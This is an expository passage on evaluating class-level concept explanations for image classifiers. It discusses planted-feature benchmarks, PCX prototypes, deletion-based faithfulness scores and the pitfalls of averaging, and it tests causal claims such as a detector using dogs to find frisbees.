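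Some image benchmarks include suppressors on purpose. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) plants tetrominoes (shapes made of four squares) in noisy pictures, and notes that most published benchmarks leave out realistic links between an object and its background. *EXACT* (2024) explains that smoothing the noise creates suppressors, because background pixels near a shape then share some of its noise and a network can use them to cancel it. Marking these pixels lowers a heatmap's score, even if the network uses them.

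### What it would mean to recover a class

A class summary should correctly identify the concepts that matter for each class, their order, and their signs. As with single pictures, the correct answers have to come from the network. Researchers could generate many pictures, add or remove one concept at a time, and average the changes in each class score.

Even then, a summary can be right about every picture and still mislead. Label 4 in the shapes dataset requires exactly one of shapes 2 and 3. Suppose a network computes this as

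$$f = \max(0, z_2 - z_3) + \max(0, z_3 - z_2).$$

In every picture with the label, LRP gives a relevance of 1 to whichever of the two shapes is present. If each shape appears in half of these pictures, both have a mean relevance of 0.5. A picture with both shapes scores 0, although a reader would naturally conclude from these means that it is an especially clear case. Five of the 15 labels involve such an "exactly one" condition, so some of their concepts have no fixed sign.

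Absent concepts are another difficulty, because each Kallow rule requires four concepts to be missing. If a channel is inactive when its concept is absent, LRP gives it a relevance of zero, so a summary made only from Kallow pictures can't show that Guffit counts against the class. To show this, researchers would have to compute relevances for the Kallow score on pictures that contain Guffit. A single average for the class would also mix two strategies, because one Kallow rule includes Krad and the other forbids it.

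The sign may also depend on the layer. In Elements, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" counted in favour of "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although a simple classifier could detect shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy from either layer. The result of testing only one of these layers would have depended on which one was chosen.

The most direct planted-feature tests of class-level scores use TCAV. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examined bone-age prediction networks that had learned to rely on a planted tag, stripe or blur. When the researchers tested for the planted feature, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe but did poorly on the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, the scores did not reveal the planted feature. Concept relevance doesn't need a list of concepts in advance,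 but someone still has to recognise what a channel responds to, and blur would probably be hard to recognise.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested concept directions in a controlled version of FunnyBirds, where the network's sensitivity to a concept was known. Directions from an ordinary linear classifier gave noisy results and distorted the TCAV scores, because such a classifier also adjusts for distracting signals. When the directions were instead based on how activations change with the concept, they recovered the correct positive sign. Errors in a class-level score can therefore come from the concept direction as well as the importance calculation.

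There is less evidence for concept relevance. Achtibat and colleagues relied on a watermark they found in real pictures, so they had no ground truth. Delzer and Bender's LRP heatmaps reveal a watermark shortcut in a network that detects smiles, but each heatmap explains only one picture. The closest test is the simulation in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, but it evaluated the ranking by what predicts the label, not by what the network uses. Nobody seems to have planted features in images and then checked whether class averages of concept relevance recover the right concepts, order and signs. FunnyBirds would be a good place to start, since its parts are known and easy to remove.

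### From simple scenes to photographs

Failures on simple scenes are more informative than successes. If a method can't rank five parts of a cartoon bird, there is little reason to trust its ranking of hundreds of channels on photographs. A method that succeeds may still fail on photographs, which contain correlated features, concepts without names and objects whose appearance varies widely. Haufe and colleagues similarly regard these benchmarks as partial validation, most useful for finding counterexamples.

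Some evidence suggests that realistic appearance alone matters little. Hesse and colleagues tried real background images and textured bird parts, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. But a background is easy to ignore when it is unrelated to the label, and in photographs the two are often related, as with snow and huskies. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds together with tests on natural images.

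Mirhaji and colleagues ran FLUENT on both kinds of picture. Their second dataset contains photographs of three groups of bees, with four concepts and one rule per group. The table shows how often FLUENT selected the expected rule with four of the networks.

| Network | Synthetic pictures | Bee photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (DINO) | 96.7% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 93.7% | 85.8% |
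| ResNet50 | 69.7% | 87.8% |

The network that did best on the synthetic pictures did worst on the bees. On the synthetic pictures, the class implied by the selected rule was correct more often than a weak classifier's answer, by 26.7 to 46.3 percentage points for three ResNets, but on the bees it was correct less often than the classifier's answer for all 12 networks.

The comparison is rough, since FLUENT chose among six rules in one case and three in the other. The answer key for the bee photographs is also worse, because Mirhaji and colleagues assigned the same concepts to every photograph in a group without checking whether the hairy hind legs, for example, were visible.

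## Scoring a class summary by deletion

If a class summary is right, the concepts it ranks highest should matter in pictures of that class. To test this, researchers delete concepts from individual pictures in the summary's order and average the resulting curves. All pictures in the same class or group share one order, whereas an ordinary concept deletion test uses a separate order for each picture.

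*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* reports an early test of this kind. Its method, ACE, ranks concepts once per class, and its developers applied these rankings to 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly. The developers also plotted the results of removing concepts in random and reversed order. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected, so one ranking could suit nearly the whole class, but many other classes are more varied.

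### Several prototypes for one class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which can give a class several summaries. For each training picture of the class, they compute the concept relevance of every channel in a layer and divide by the sum of the absolute values, which turns relevances into shares. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the pictures as a few overlapping clouds of points:

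$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i).$$

Here $\nu$ is a picture's list of relevances, and cloud $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$, centre $\mu_i$ and a shape described by $\Sigma_i$. Each centre is a prototype. A new picture belongs to the prototype whose cloud makes the picture's relevances most likely.

The class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, shows why one summary may not be enough. One of eight prototypes for a ResNet-18 represented a group of images of men in uniform whose heads had been cropped out. Concepts for uniforms had high relevance in this group, while a concept for dome-like shapes had almost none. An average over the whole class would hide that the network can predict "pickelhaube" when the helmet is not in the image.

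Using shares prevents pictures with high scores from dominating the average, but it can change the ranking. Suppose two concepts have relevances of 8 and 2 in one picture, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. Concept 1 has the higher mean relevance (4.05 against 1.45), so deleting it lowers the average score more. But concept 2 ranks first by mean share (0.55 against 0.45) because on average it makes up a larger part of a picture's explanation.

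### How the prototypes scored

Dreyer and colleagues tested the prototypes on 20 ImageNet classes. For each picture, they found the nearest prototype of its class, set channels to zero in the order given by that prototype, and measured the change in the class score. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve of these changes, averaged over several layers. Higher scores are better.

| Prototypes built from | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
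|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 12.2 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| LRP, mixed rules | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| Maximum activation | 11.9 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Mean activation | 11.1 | 13.1 | 5.9 |

(The mixed version uses the z⁺ rule in convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the later dense layers.)

Relevance beats activation on all three networks, as it generally did in concept flipping. On the VGG-16, the epsilon rule leads maximum activation by only 0.3, or about 2.5 per cent, but the lead is probably real because the standard error of each score is 0.07. The lead is larger on the ResNet-18 (1.7) and the EfficientNet (1.1).

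These scores are hard to interpret without scores for a random order and for each picture's own order to compare them with. A random order would show how much of the 12.2 comes from switching off channels regardless of the summary. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) includes a random order in its tests of networks that find floods and cars in drone pictures. In those tests, ranking channels by activation was only slightly better than ranking them at random. If the same were true of the VGG-16, its relevance prototypes would also be only a little better than chance.

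Heydari and colleagues also made PCX prototypes for their networks, but their deletion test used each prediction's own relevances, not the prototypes. Their good scores for LRP are therefore evidence only that the individual explanations are faithful.

### A misleading summary can pass

A small example shows what a picture's own order would add. Suppose a class score is the sum of the relevances of three concepts. Half the pictures have relevances of (4, 0, 2.5) and the other half have (0, 4, 2.5), so the class mean is (2, 2, 2.5).

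The network relies mainly on concept 1 in half the pictures and on concept 2 in the other half. Concept 3 is never the most relevant concept in a picture, but it ranks first in this summary, so a reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network recognises the class mainly by concept 3.

The table compares mean scores as concepts are deleted. The class order is 3, 1, 2, and swapping the tied concepts 1 and 2 makes no difference.

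| Deletion order | No deletions | One | Two | Three | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class order (3, 1, 2) | 6.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.375 |
| Order 1, 2, 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.125 |
| Random order | 6.5 | 4.33 | 2.17 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Each picture's own order | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |

The misleading summary passes the deletion test, scoring better than both a random order and the order that starts with the two concepts that rank highest in the pictures.

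As with single pictures, the test can't fail when the score is a sum. If the summary comes from the same pictures used in the test, ranking by mean relevance then gives the lowest average curve possible for any order shared by all the pictures. The test can fail in a hidden layer with non-linear steps above it. But in the ResNet-18, the last of the four layers that Dreyer and colleagues tested leads straight to a weighted sum, so success there is close to guaranteed.

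Each picture's own order reveals the problem. Write $D_{\text{class}}$, $D_{\text{own}}$ and $D_{\text{rand}}$ for the mean drops with the class order, each picture's own order and a random order. The share of the possible improvement that survives averaging is

$$\frac{D_{\text{class}} - D_{\text{rand}}}{D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{rand}}} = \frac{3.375 - 3.25}{4.25 - 3.25} = 0.125.$$

So the summary achieves only an eighth of the individual explanations' improvement over chance. A share near 1 would mean that one ranking suits nearly every picture. The share is informative only if the individual rankings are clearly better than random, because otherwise its denominator is close to zero.

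The average fails here because it mixes how often a concept matters with how strongly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes a related distinction by splitting a concept's importance for a class into prevalence (how often the concept occurs) and reliability (how diagnostic it is of the class). Reporting both would show that concepts 1 and 2 are strong but occasional and that concept 3 is weaker but constant, but not that concepts 1 and 2 never occur together. To show that, the summary has to separate the two kinds of picture.

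### Why more prototypes barely changed the score

In the example, two prototypes, (4, 0, 2.5) and (0, 4, 2.5), would solve the problem by giving every picture its own best order. *Effector* (2024), a software package for models that use tabular data, applies the same remedy to aggregation bias, where an average curve hides differing behaviour. It splits the data into regions and draws one curve for each.

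Dreyer and colleagues found that using more prototypes did not significantly improve faithfulness when they deleted all the concepts one after another, although one would expect it to. It did improve faithfulness when they deleted only the top 10 per cent of concepts. They suggest that a prototype close to the picture is better for identifying the first few concepts, while the broader view given by a few prototypes works better later in the deletion.

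Sampling error is a plausible reason why the broader view helps, though this hasn't been established. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training pictures, so eight prototypes have about 160 each. That may be enough to estimate a large relevance but too few to order the hundreds of small ones that determine most of the curve. The groups may also share most of their concepts, in which case splitting the class gains little. Researchers could test for sampling error by splitting each class at random into groups of the same sizes. If the later part of the curve got worse in the same way, group size would be the cause.

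The early part of the curve matters more for most statements about a class. In a layer with 512 channels, even the top 10 per cent is 51 channels, far more than anyone would name when describing how a network recognises a fireboat. The summary of that class showed boats spraying water when it used one prototype, and using more prototypes separated those boats from ones that don't spray water. A score that covers all the channels can easily miss an improvement like this.

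### Stability, sparseness and coverage

Dreyer and colleagues also measured properties of the prototypes that don't depend on deletion:

- **Stability** is how little the prototypes change when the data change. They computed five prototypes on each of ten subsets of the data, matched the prototypes between subsets and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions.
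- **Sparseness** is how far a prototype concentrates on a few concepts. They compared the absolute values in each prototype with a list in which all concepts are equal. The less similar the two are, the sparser the prototype.
- **Coverage** is how often new pictures are assigned to the right prototype. They took eight animal classes from the same family, such as eight kinds of snake, made one prototype for each, and assigned other pictures to the most likely prototype.

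These are the scores for three kinds of prototype, again in the order VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0:

| Measure | LRP, epsilon rule | LRP, mixed rules | Maximum activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 21.0 / 22.8 / 14.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 |

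Activation prototypes are the most stable, but stability is weak evidence that they are right. A summary that gave every concept the same relevance would be perfectly stable. The misleading mean in the example would also be stable, as long as each subset contained equal numbers of both kinds of picture.

Sparseness can reveal some of the distortion caused by averaging, although a sparse summary can still include the wrong concepts. Mixing two strategies makes the summary look more evenly spread than the explanation of any single picture in it. For example, the mean (2, 2, 2.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a list of equal values, compared with 0.80 for (4, 0, 2.5). Consistent with this, sparseness rose with the number of prototypes in the PCX experiments, while stability fell.

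The methods differ far more in coverage than in faithfulness. The epsilon rule's coverage is 1.7 to 2 times that of maximum activation, and guessing among eight classes would score 12.5. On the VGG-16, the mixed rules give slightly more faithful prototypes than the epsilon rule (12.6 against 12.2) but much lower coverage (42.3 against 56.4). Prototypes that separate groups of pictures well therefore don't always give the best order for deletion.

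Part of relevance's large lead in coverage may come from the design of the test, because relevances depend on which class score they explain. Suppose two pictures both have activations of (1, 1), the weights for "lion" are (3, 1), and the weights for "tiger" are (1, 3). Explaining one picture as a lion and the other as a tiger gives relevances of (3, 1) and (1, 3), which are easy to tell apart even though the activations are identical. Within one class, every explanation is for the same class score, so relevance loses this advantage. Coverage therefore shows that relevance prototypes can distinguish eight kinds of snake, but it is weaker evidence that they can distinguish two ways of recognising the same kind of snake.

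The shape of each cloud matters too. Assigning pictures by the full Gaussian mixture gave coverage of 71.3 on the EfficientNet, compared with 66.9 for k-means, which uses only distances to the centres. The difference on the VGG-16 was less than a point. Estimating the shapes takes a lot of data, since a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 separate variances and covariances. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few pictures.

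### When positive and negative relevances cancel

A concept's relevance can also cancel out in a class average because the concept counts for the class in some pictures and against it in others. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives an example in which three relevances of $v$, $v$ and $-2v$ average to zero, although none is small. The example averages over explanation methods, but the arithmetic is the same for pictures.

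Averaging the deletion curves doesn't reveal when positive and negative relevances have cancelled, because the changes in the score cancel as well. Suppose half the pictures have relevances of (3, 1, 4) and the other half have (−3, 1, 4). The scores are 8 and 2, with a mean of 5. Deleting concept 1 changes both scores to 5, which leaves the mean unchanged. The summary gives concept 1 a relevance of zero, and the average deletion curve appears to confirm this because it doesn't change when the concept is deleted. However, the mean *absolute* change is 3, the second largest of the three concepts. Researchers should therefore record the size of the change in each picture's score as well as the average change.

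Heydari and colleagues' network had four prototypes for cars: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and various blurry cars. The blurry group's relevances were almost the reverse of the class average, with a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the class mean. In this group, concepts that usually support "car" mostly count against it, so deleting them in the class order would tend to raise the score. The group would hardly affect the average curve, because it made up only 11 per cent of the training examples. Heydari and colleagues attribute the difference to poor data quality. Another possible explanation is that the network's scores for these cars were below zero. LRP relevances add up to the score, so they would then be mostly negative.

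*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* measured how averaging affects the signs of relevances in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The relevances explained a small classifier that used the model's internal features to judge film reviews, while the deletion test measured GPT-2 Small's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The table shows rank correlations between relevance and the effect of deletion, counting only features active in the sentence.

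| Classifier and question | Sentence's own relevances | Averaged relevances |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: which features matter? | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear: in which direction? | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network: which features matter? | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Neural network: in which direction? | 0.094 | −0.438 |

For the neural network, averaged relevances were clearly better than individual relevances at identifying the important features. They were misleading about direction, though individual relevances weren't good at indicating it either.

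However, some of this failure comes from the baseline, because these relevances compare each feature with its average over a background sample of reviews. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and an activation of 3 in half the reviews and 0 in the rest has an average activation of 1.5. Its relevance is +3 when active and −3 when inactive, so the mean is zero by construction. With real samples, the sign of the mean depends largely on whether the feature happened to appear more often in the background sample or in the reviews being averaged. LRP has no such baseline, and averaging over positive reviews alone would also avoid the problem. The result is a good reason to check signs, but it doesn't show that every class average loses them.

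Another, simpler reason averages fail on individual inputs is that many features that rank high on average are absent from a given sentence, and deleting an absent feature does nothing. In the comparison, with inactive features included, the averaged relevances had a correlation of −0.269 for importance with the linear classifier, compared with 0.414 for the sentence's own relevances. Deleting concepts in a class-wide order wastes steps on absent concepts in the same way.

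### Pictures the summary has not seen

A class summary can overfit the pictures it was built from. If a class had one prototype for every picture, each picture would get its own deletion order, and the gap between the class-level and picture-level curves would vanish even though nothing had been summarised. Testing whether the prototypes describe the class therefore requires new pictures.

Ideally, the test pictures should also be new to the network. To measure coverage, Dreyer and colleagues made prototypes from half of ImageNet's training pictures and tested them on the other half. This split guards against overfitting by the mixture, but the network was trained on both halves. It may process pictures from its training data differently from new ones, for instance by relying on memorised details.

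Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared ways of ranking concepts on test pictures, using 8 from each of 50 randomly selected classes. They kept the layer and concepts the same for every ranking, so that differences in the curves came from the order alone. Using test pictures and keeping the layer and concepts fixed would also suit a test of class summaries, but eight pictures are too few to judge a single class. If a network uses some strategy in a fifth of a class's pictures, as the Fisher-vector classifier did with the horse tag, a random sample of eight will include none of those pictures about 17 per cent of the time.

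### Scores for each class

An average over classes can hide complete failure in some of them. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, showed this for networks that classify time series, such as sensor readings. They used the gap between deleting the least and the most relevant points first, and subtracted a penalty for differences between classes. With two classes of equal size and the full penalty, the adjusted score is simply the score of the worse class:

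$$\frac{s_1 + s_0}{2} - \frac{|s_1 - s_0|}{2} = \min(s_1, s_0).$$

On FordA, a standard two-class dataset, one explanation method had an average score of 0.198, among the best for that network, but an adjusted score of 0.000. So one class scored about 0.396 and the other scored zero.

Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate the replacement values with particular classes. If a network associates a flat line with class 0, flattening part of a class 0 recording won't lower the class 0 score, however good the explanation is. Their evidence is from time series, but the same effect could occur with image classifiers that classify blacked-out pictures as mazes or cartons.

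A low score for one class may also mean that the network has little evidence to delete. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, created eight artificial datasets with patterns at known locations. In each dataset, the two classes contained the same kind of pattern but differed in its strength or length. Explanations located the pattern better for the class where it was stronger or longer in seven of the eight datasets, but the class with the better deletion scores was often not the one whose explanations located the pattern better. A network that chooses between only two classes can recognise the one with the weaker pattern by the absence of the stronger pattern. The explanation then has no particular place to mark, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is poor.

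In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), removing each class's top five concepts lowered the network's performance on 962 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This count by class is more informative than an average, but it needs a control. The method removes a concept by setting weights to zero, and removing the top concept for "lionfish" alone zeroed 204 of 2,048 weights. If each of the other four concepts used as many weights, without overlap, about half the weights would be zeroed. Zeroing the same number of random weights would show how much of the drop in performance is due to the choice of concepts.

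The result of a deletion test also depends on which score researchers record. Suppose fur adds 5 points to both "beagle" and "foxhound", while tail shape adds 2 points to "beagle" only. A summary of the beagle class ranks fur first, and deleting fur lowers the beagle score most, but fur doesn't help the network choose between the two breeds. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) found that concepts contribute heavily to both the beagle and foxhound classes, and ranks them by how they affect one class compared with another. PCX's deletion test recorded only the class's own score, so a prototype made up of features that beagles share with other dogs could still pass.

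## Testing a specific statement about a class

A class summary ranks many concepts, but readers usually take a single statement from it, such as "the model detects frisbees partly by dogs". If this causal claim is true, removing the dog from a picture of a dog and a frisbee should make the frisbee harder for the model to detect, and adding a dog to a picture of a frisbee should make it easier. High relevance for dogs makes the claim plausible, but confirming it requires testing these predictions.

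### How dogs became a candidate

Dreyer and colleagues noticed the dogs while studying L-CRP, their version of concept relevance for networks that locate objects. They were looking for concepts that help to detect an object but lie outside it. They gave each concept a context score, which is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box, averaged over $n$ pictures:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{R^{+}_{\text{outside}}(x)}{R^{+}_{\text{total}}(x)}.$$

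If a concept has a positive relevance of 6 on a dog and 2 inside the frisbee's box, its context score for that picture is 0.75. The score must be calculated separately for each class because a concept can belong to the object in some classes and to the background in others. In YOLOv6, for example, one concept for wavy textures covered blankets on beds, feathers on birds and the water around boats.

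To check the context scores, they altered the background and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. With $x'$ for the altered picture, a concept's background sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{|R(x)-R(x')|}{\max(|R(x)|,\,|R(x')|)}.$$

They took the 50 most relevant concepts of a class and, for each one, the 15 detections in which it was most relevant. They covered the background with grey noise, coloured noise, plain grey or a random colour, either completely or at half strength. If the context scores are right, concepts with a high $C$ should also have a high $S$. The table shows the correlation and the root-mean-square difference between $C$ and $S$ for three ways of calculating $C$.

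| $C$ calculated from | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap of the input | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance map inside the layer | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation map inside the layer | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.55 means that context scores account for about 30 per cent of the variation in sensitivity, and 0.80 means 64 per cent. Activation correlates almost as strongly with sensitivity but greatly overestimates how much of a concept lies in the background. In a picture of several giraffes, for example, the concept for spotted skin is active on all of them, including those outside the box.

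The main weakness of $S$ is that it measures the change in a concept's relevance, not in the network's output. If a concept's relevance falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its sensitivity is 0.75, even if the class score hardly moves from 10. Context scores are therefore good for finding candidates, but the claim about the dogs needed a separate test.

### Two tests with a frisbee

Dreyer and colleagues tested in two ways whether YOLOv6 uses dogs to detect frisbees. When they used inpainting to remove the dog from a picture, the model no longer detected the frisbee. They also set three dog channels in a 512-channel layer to zero, one after another, without changing the picture. This lowered the frisbee's class score by about 6 per cent when a dog was present and had no significant effect when there was no dog.

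Getting from that 6 per cent to "the model detects frisbees partly by dogs" requires five premises:

1. The channels stand for dogs.
2. Setting them to zero removes the dog and nothing else.
3. The score falls because the network has lost evidence, and not because the altered layer confuses it.
4. The effect is specific to frisbees.
5. The effect holds across pictures of frisbees, including pictures that nobody tested.

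Any of these could be false even if the measurement is perfectly accurate.

### Do the channels stand for dogs?

Dreyer and colleagues identified the dog channels by looking at the frisbee detections in which those channels were most relevant. These pictures show what a channel contributes to one class when it is most relevant, but the channel may do something else in other classes.

A channel's name can mislead if it describes only some of what the channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues found channel 361 of a VGG-16 through the watermark on a picture of a safe, then searched for other classes in which it had high relevance. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, but the channel was also relevant for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it as "the watermark channel" would therefore also have removed legitimate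 evidence for pumas.

How often this happens depends partly on whether single units mix unrelated concepts, as some do. For example, one neuron in a small language model is active in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations.

Channels in an image classifier may differ from neurons in a language model. But even if mixed channels are rare, a test that deletes many channels can easily include some. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel independently has a 90 per cent chance of having one main function. Then the chance that all 20 watermark channels on the safe have one main function is only about 12 per cent.

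A unit that mainly detects one feature can also be mislabeled. Channel 361 may detect only thin white lines, which watermarks, whiskers and cobwebs all contain. If so, the channel doesn't mix separate concepts, and the label "watermark" is too narrow.

A concept can also be spread over many units that each have a single function. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the neural network interpretability company Goodfire, describes a vision model as representing a rabbit in a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Achtibat and colleagues likewise expect sets of channels to encode most concepts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) therefore analyzed groups of directions instead of single channels to study a VGG-16's use of watermarks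 on cartons.

Checking a label requires pictures that weren't used to choose it. For the dog channels, these should include dogs without frisbees, other furry animals, and people playing frisbee in the same sort of park. The result for frisbees without dogs helps a little because it suggests that the channels weren't responding to the frisbee itself, but the result would have been the same if the channels represented "fur" or "four legs".

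### What else disappears with the dog

Setting a channel to zero removes everything the channel responds to, anywhere in the picture. If a safe has numbers around its dial, for instance, setting the channels for written characters to zero removes the numbers along with the watermark. The test would then overstate how much the watermark helped.

Deletion can also remove too little, since three channels out of 512 probably don't hold all the network's information about a dog. Inpainting removes the whole animal, but it can also alter other objects in the image. For example, if the dog has the frisbee in its mouth, painting over the dog may change the frisbee's visible outline.

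Both methods made the frisbee harder to detect, which is reassuring because they have different side effects. However, the sizes of the effects don't obviously match. Suppose the frisbee's score is 2, which a detector would usually convert to a probability of 88 per cent. A 6 per cent drop takes the score to 1.88 and the probability to 87 per cent, which would rarely make the detector miss the frisbee. Either the picture was a borderline case before the inpainting, or the dog contributes much more than those three channels carry.

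Researchers could check whether the deletion removed the dog by training a simple classifier to recognise dogs from the layer's activations. If the classifier still works after the deletion, the activations still contain much of the information about the dog. A second classifier, trained to recognise the frisbee, would show whether the deletion had also damaged information it should have preserved.

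### Lost evidence or a confused network

Unusual activations can lower a score even when no evidence is missing. Comparing pictures with and without dogs doesn't rule this out, because the dog channels are presumably almost inactive when there is no dog, so setting them to zero hardly changes the layer. A fairer control would zero three other channels that are just as active in the same picture, such as channels for grass. If the frisbee's score fell by 6 per cent again, the drop would not be specific to the dog channels.

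Another approach is to add the suspected evidence instead of removing it. Damaging a picture usually lowers the score for the correct class, so damage is a poor explanation if the score rises. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) used this approach for cartons. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, usually naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the validation pictures of cartons do. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48 per cent of those validation cartons, compared with 76 per cent of pictures across all classes.

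Li and colleagues then put a transparent watermark on every validation picture. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with cartons. The table shows the resulting changes in percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy on cartons | Accuracy on all classes | Average probability of "carton", all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +40 | −26.7 | +7.56 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | +34 | −6.2 | +0.82 |
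| CLIP, trained on 400 million web pictures | +12 | −4.9 | +0.03 |
| Average of all models tested | +26.7 | −10.7 | +1.74 |

Adding the watermark raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons from 48 to 88 per cent, even though the watermark covered part of each carton. This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy after deleting it would have been. The statement still needs the word "partly", because the network recognised almost half of the cartons without a watermark.

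The remaining alternative explanation is that any text across a picture would have the same effect. Unfamiliar damage can push a network towards particular answers, and "carton" was one of the answers that became more common when Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of pictures. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested this explanation by adding strings of seven random Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits at random positions in 998 ImageNet pictures. They then measured how well each class score in 20 networks separated the marked pictures from the originals. Class scores were much better at detecting Chinese characters than any of the others, so the networks were not just reacting to text in general.

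### Is the effect specific to the class?

The same experiment shows that the watermark affects classes other than "carton". When Bykov and colleagues added Chinese characters, "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" were also among the classes whose scores rose most reliably. In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the characters. Some scores reliably fell, so the absence of Chinese characters counted as evidence for those classes. With the other kinds of text, the most responsive classes were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", where text belongs.

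This agrees with the search that linked channel 361 to whistles and mops. In that search, Achtibat and colleagues started from real pictures and found classes in which the network had used the channel. Bykov and colleagues added characters to pictures and measured the response, a method that can test the candidate classes the search produces.

Li and colleagues' figures also suggest that "carton" explains only part of the lost accuracy. The ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.56 points, from almost nothing. With an average that low, the network can have given "carton" a probability above one half in at most about 15 per cent of the pictures. The other mistakes must have been less confident predictions of "carton" or different wrong answers. For the CLIP model in the table, almost none of the lost accuracy can be due to predictions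 of "carton".

A rise in one class score doesn't show that the watermark helps the network choose between classes, just as it doesn't for fur on beagles and foxhounds. A test of specificity should therefore record the scores of competing classes too. For the frisbee, that would mean checking whether deleting the dog channels also lowers the scores for balls, people and everything else in the picture. If it does, the dog may be helping the network detect objects in general.

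Dreyer and colleagues tested specificity another way, by deleting the concepts for one class and measuring the effect on the score for another, in both directions. Deleting "person" concepts lowered the score for surfboards more than deleting "surfboard" concepts lowered the score for people. In some pictures, deleting three person concepts was enough to make YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. They point out that 97 per cent of surfboards in the training data appear with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard.

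A surfboard is much stronger evidence of a person than a person is of a surfboard. If half of all pictures contain a person, seeing a surfboard multiplies the odds of a person by about 32, whereas seeing a person only doubles the odds of a surfboard. A network that used evidence in proportion to its strength would rely on surfboards to detect people. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the result to what the network had to learn. People appeared in so many settings that it had to recognise them without help from their surroundings, but it rarely had to recognise surfboards that appeared alone. This explanation seems plausible, and it means that dataset statistics can't replace a test of the network.

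### Which pictures of the class does it hold for?

The dog channels had no significant effect on frisbee pictures without dogs, so the statement can't apply to every frisbee picture. If a third of the frisbee pictures contained a dog, a 6 per cent drop in those alone would average out to 2 per cent for the class, and both numbers are needed to describe the class well.

SpRAy looks for such groups by clustering a class's heatmaps. It links each heatmap to the few most similar ones, then looks for groups with many links within them and few between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links indicate how many groups there are, because each completely separate group adds an eigenvalue of zero. A few eigenvalues near zero followed by a large jump therefore suggest a few distinct strategies. A person still has to look at the images in each group and decide what the strategy is.

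Besides the horse tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to find a shortcut in how a neural network detected aeroplanes. The network needed square pictures, so the software had filled the empty strips at the edges by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them to detect aeroplanes. People who had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed how the software filled the strips, which strongly affected the network's output. This test isolates the effect of the strips unusually well because it leaves the aeroplane unchanged.

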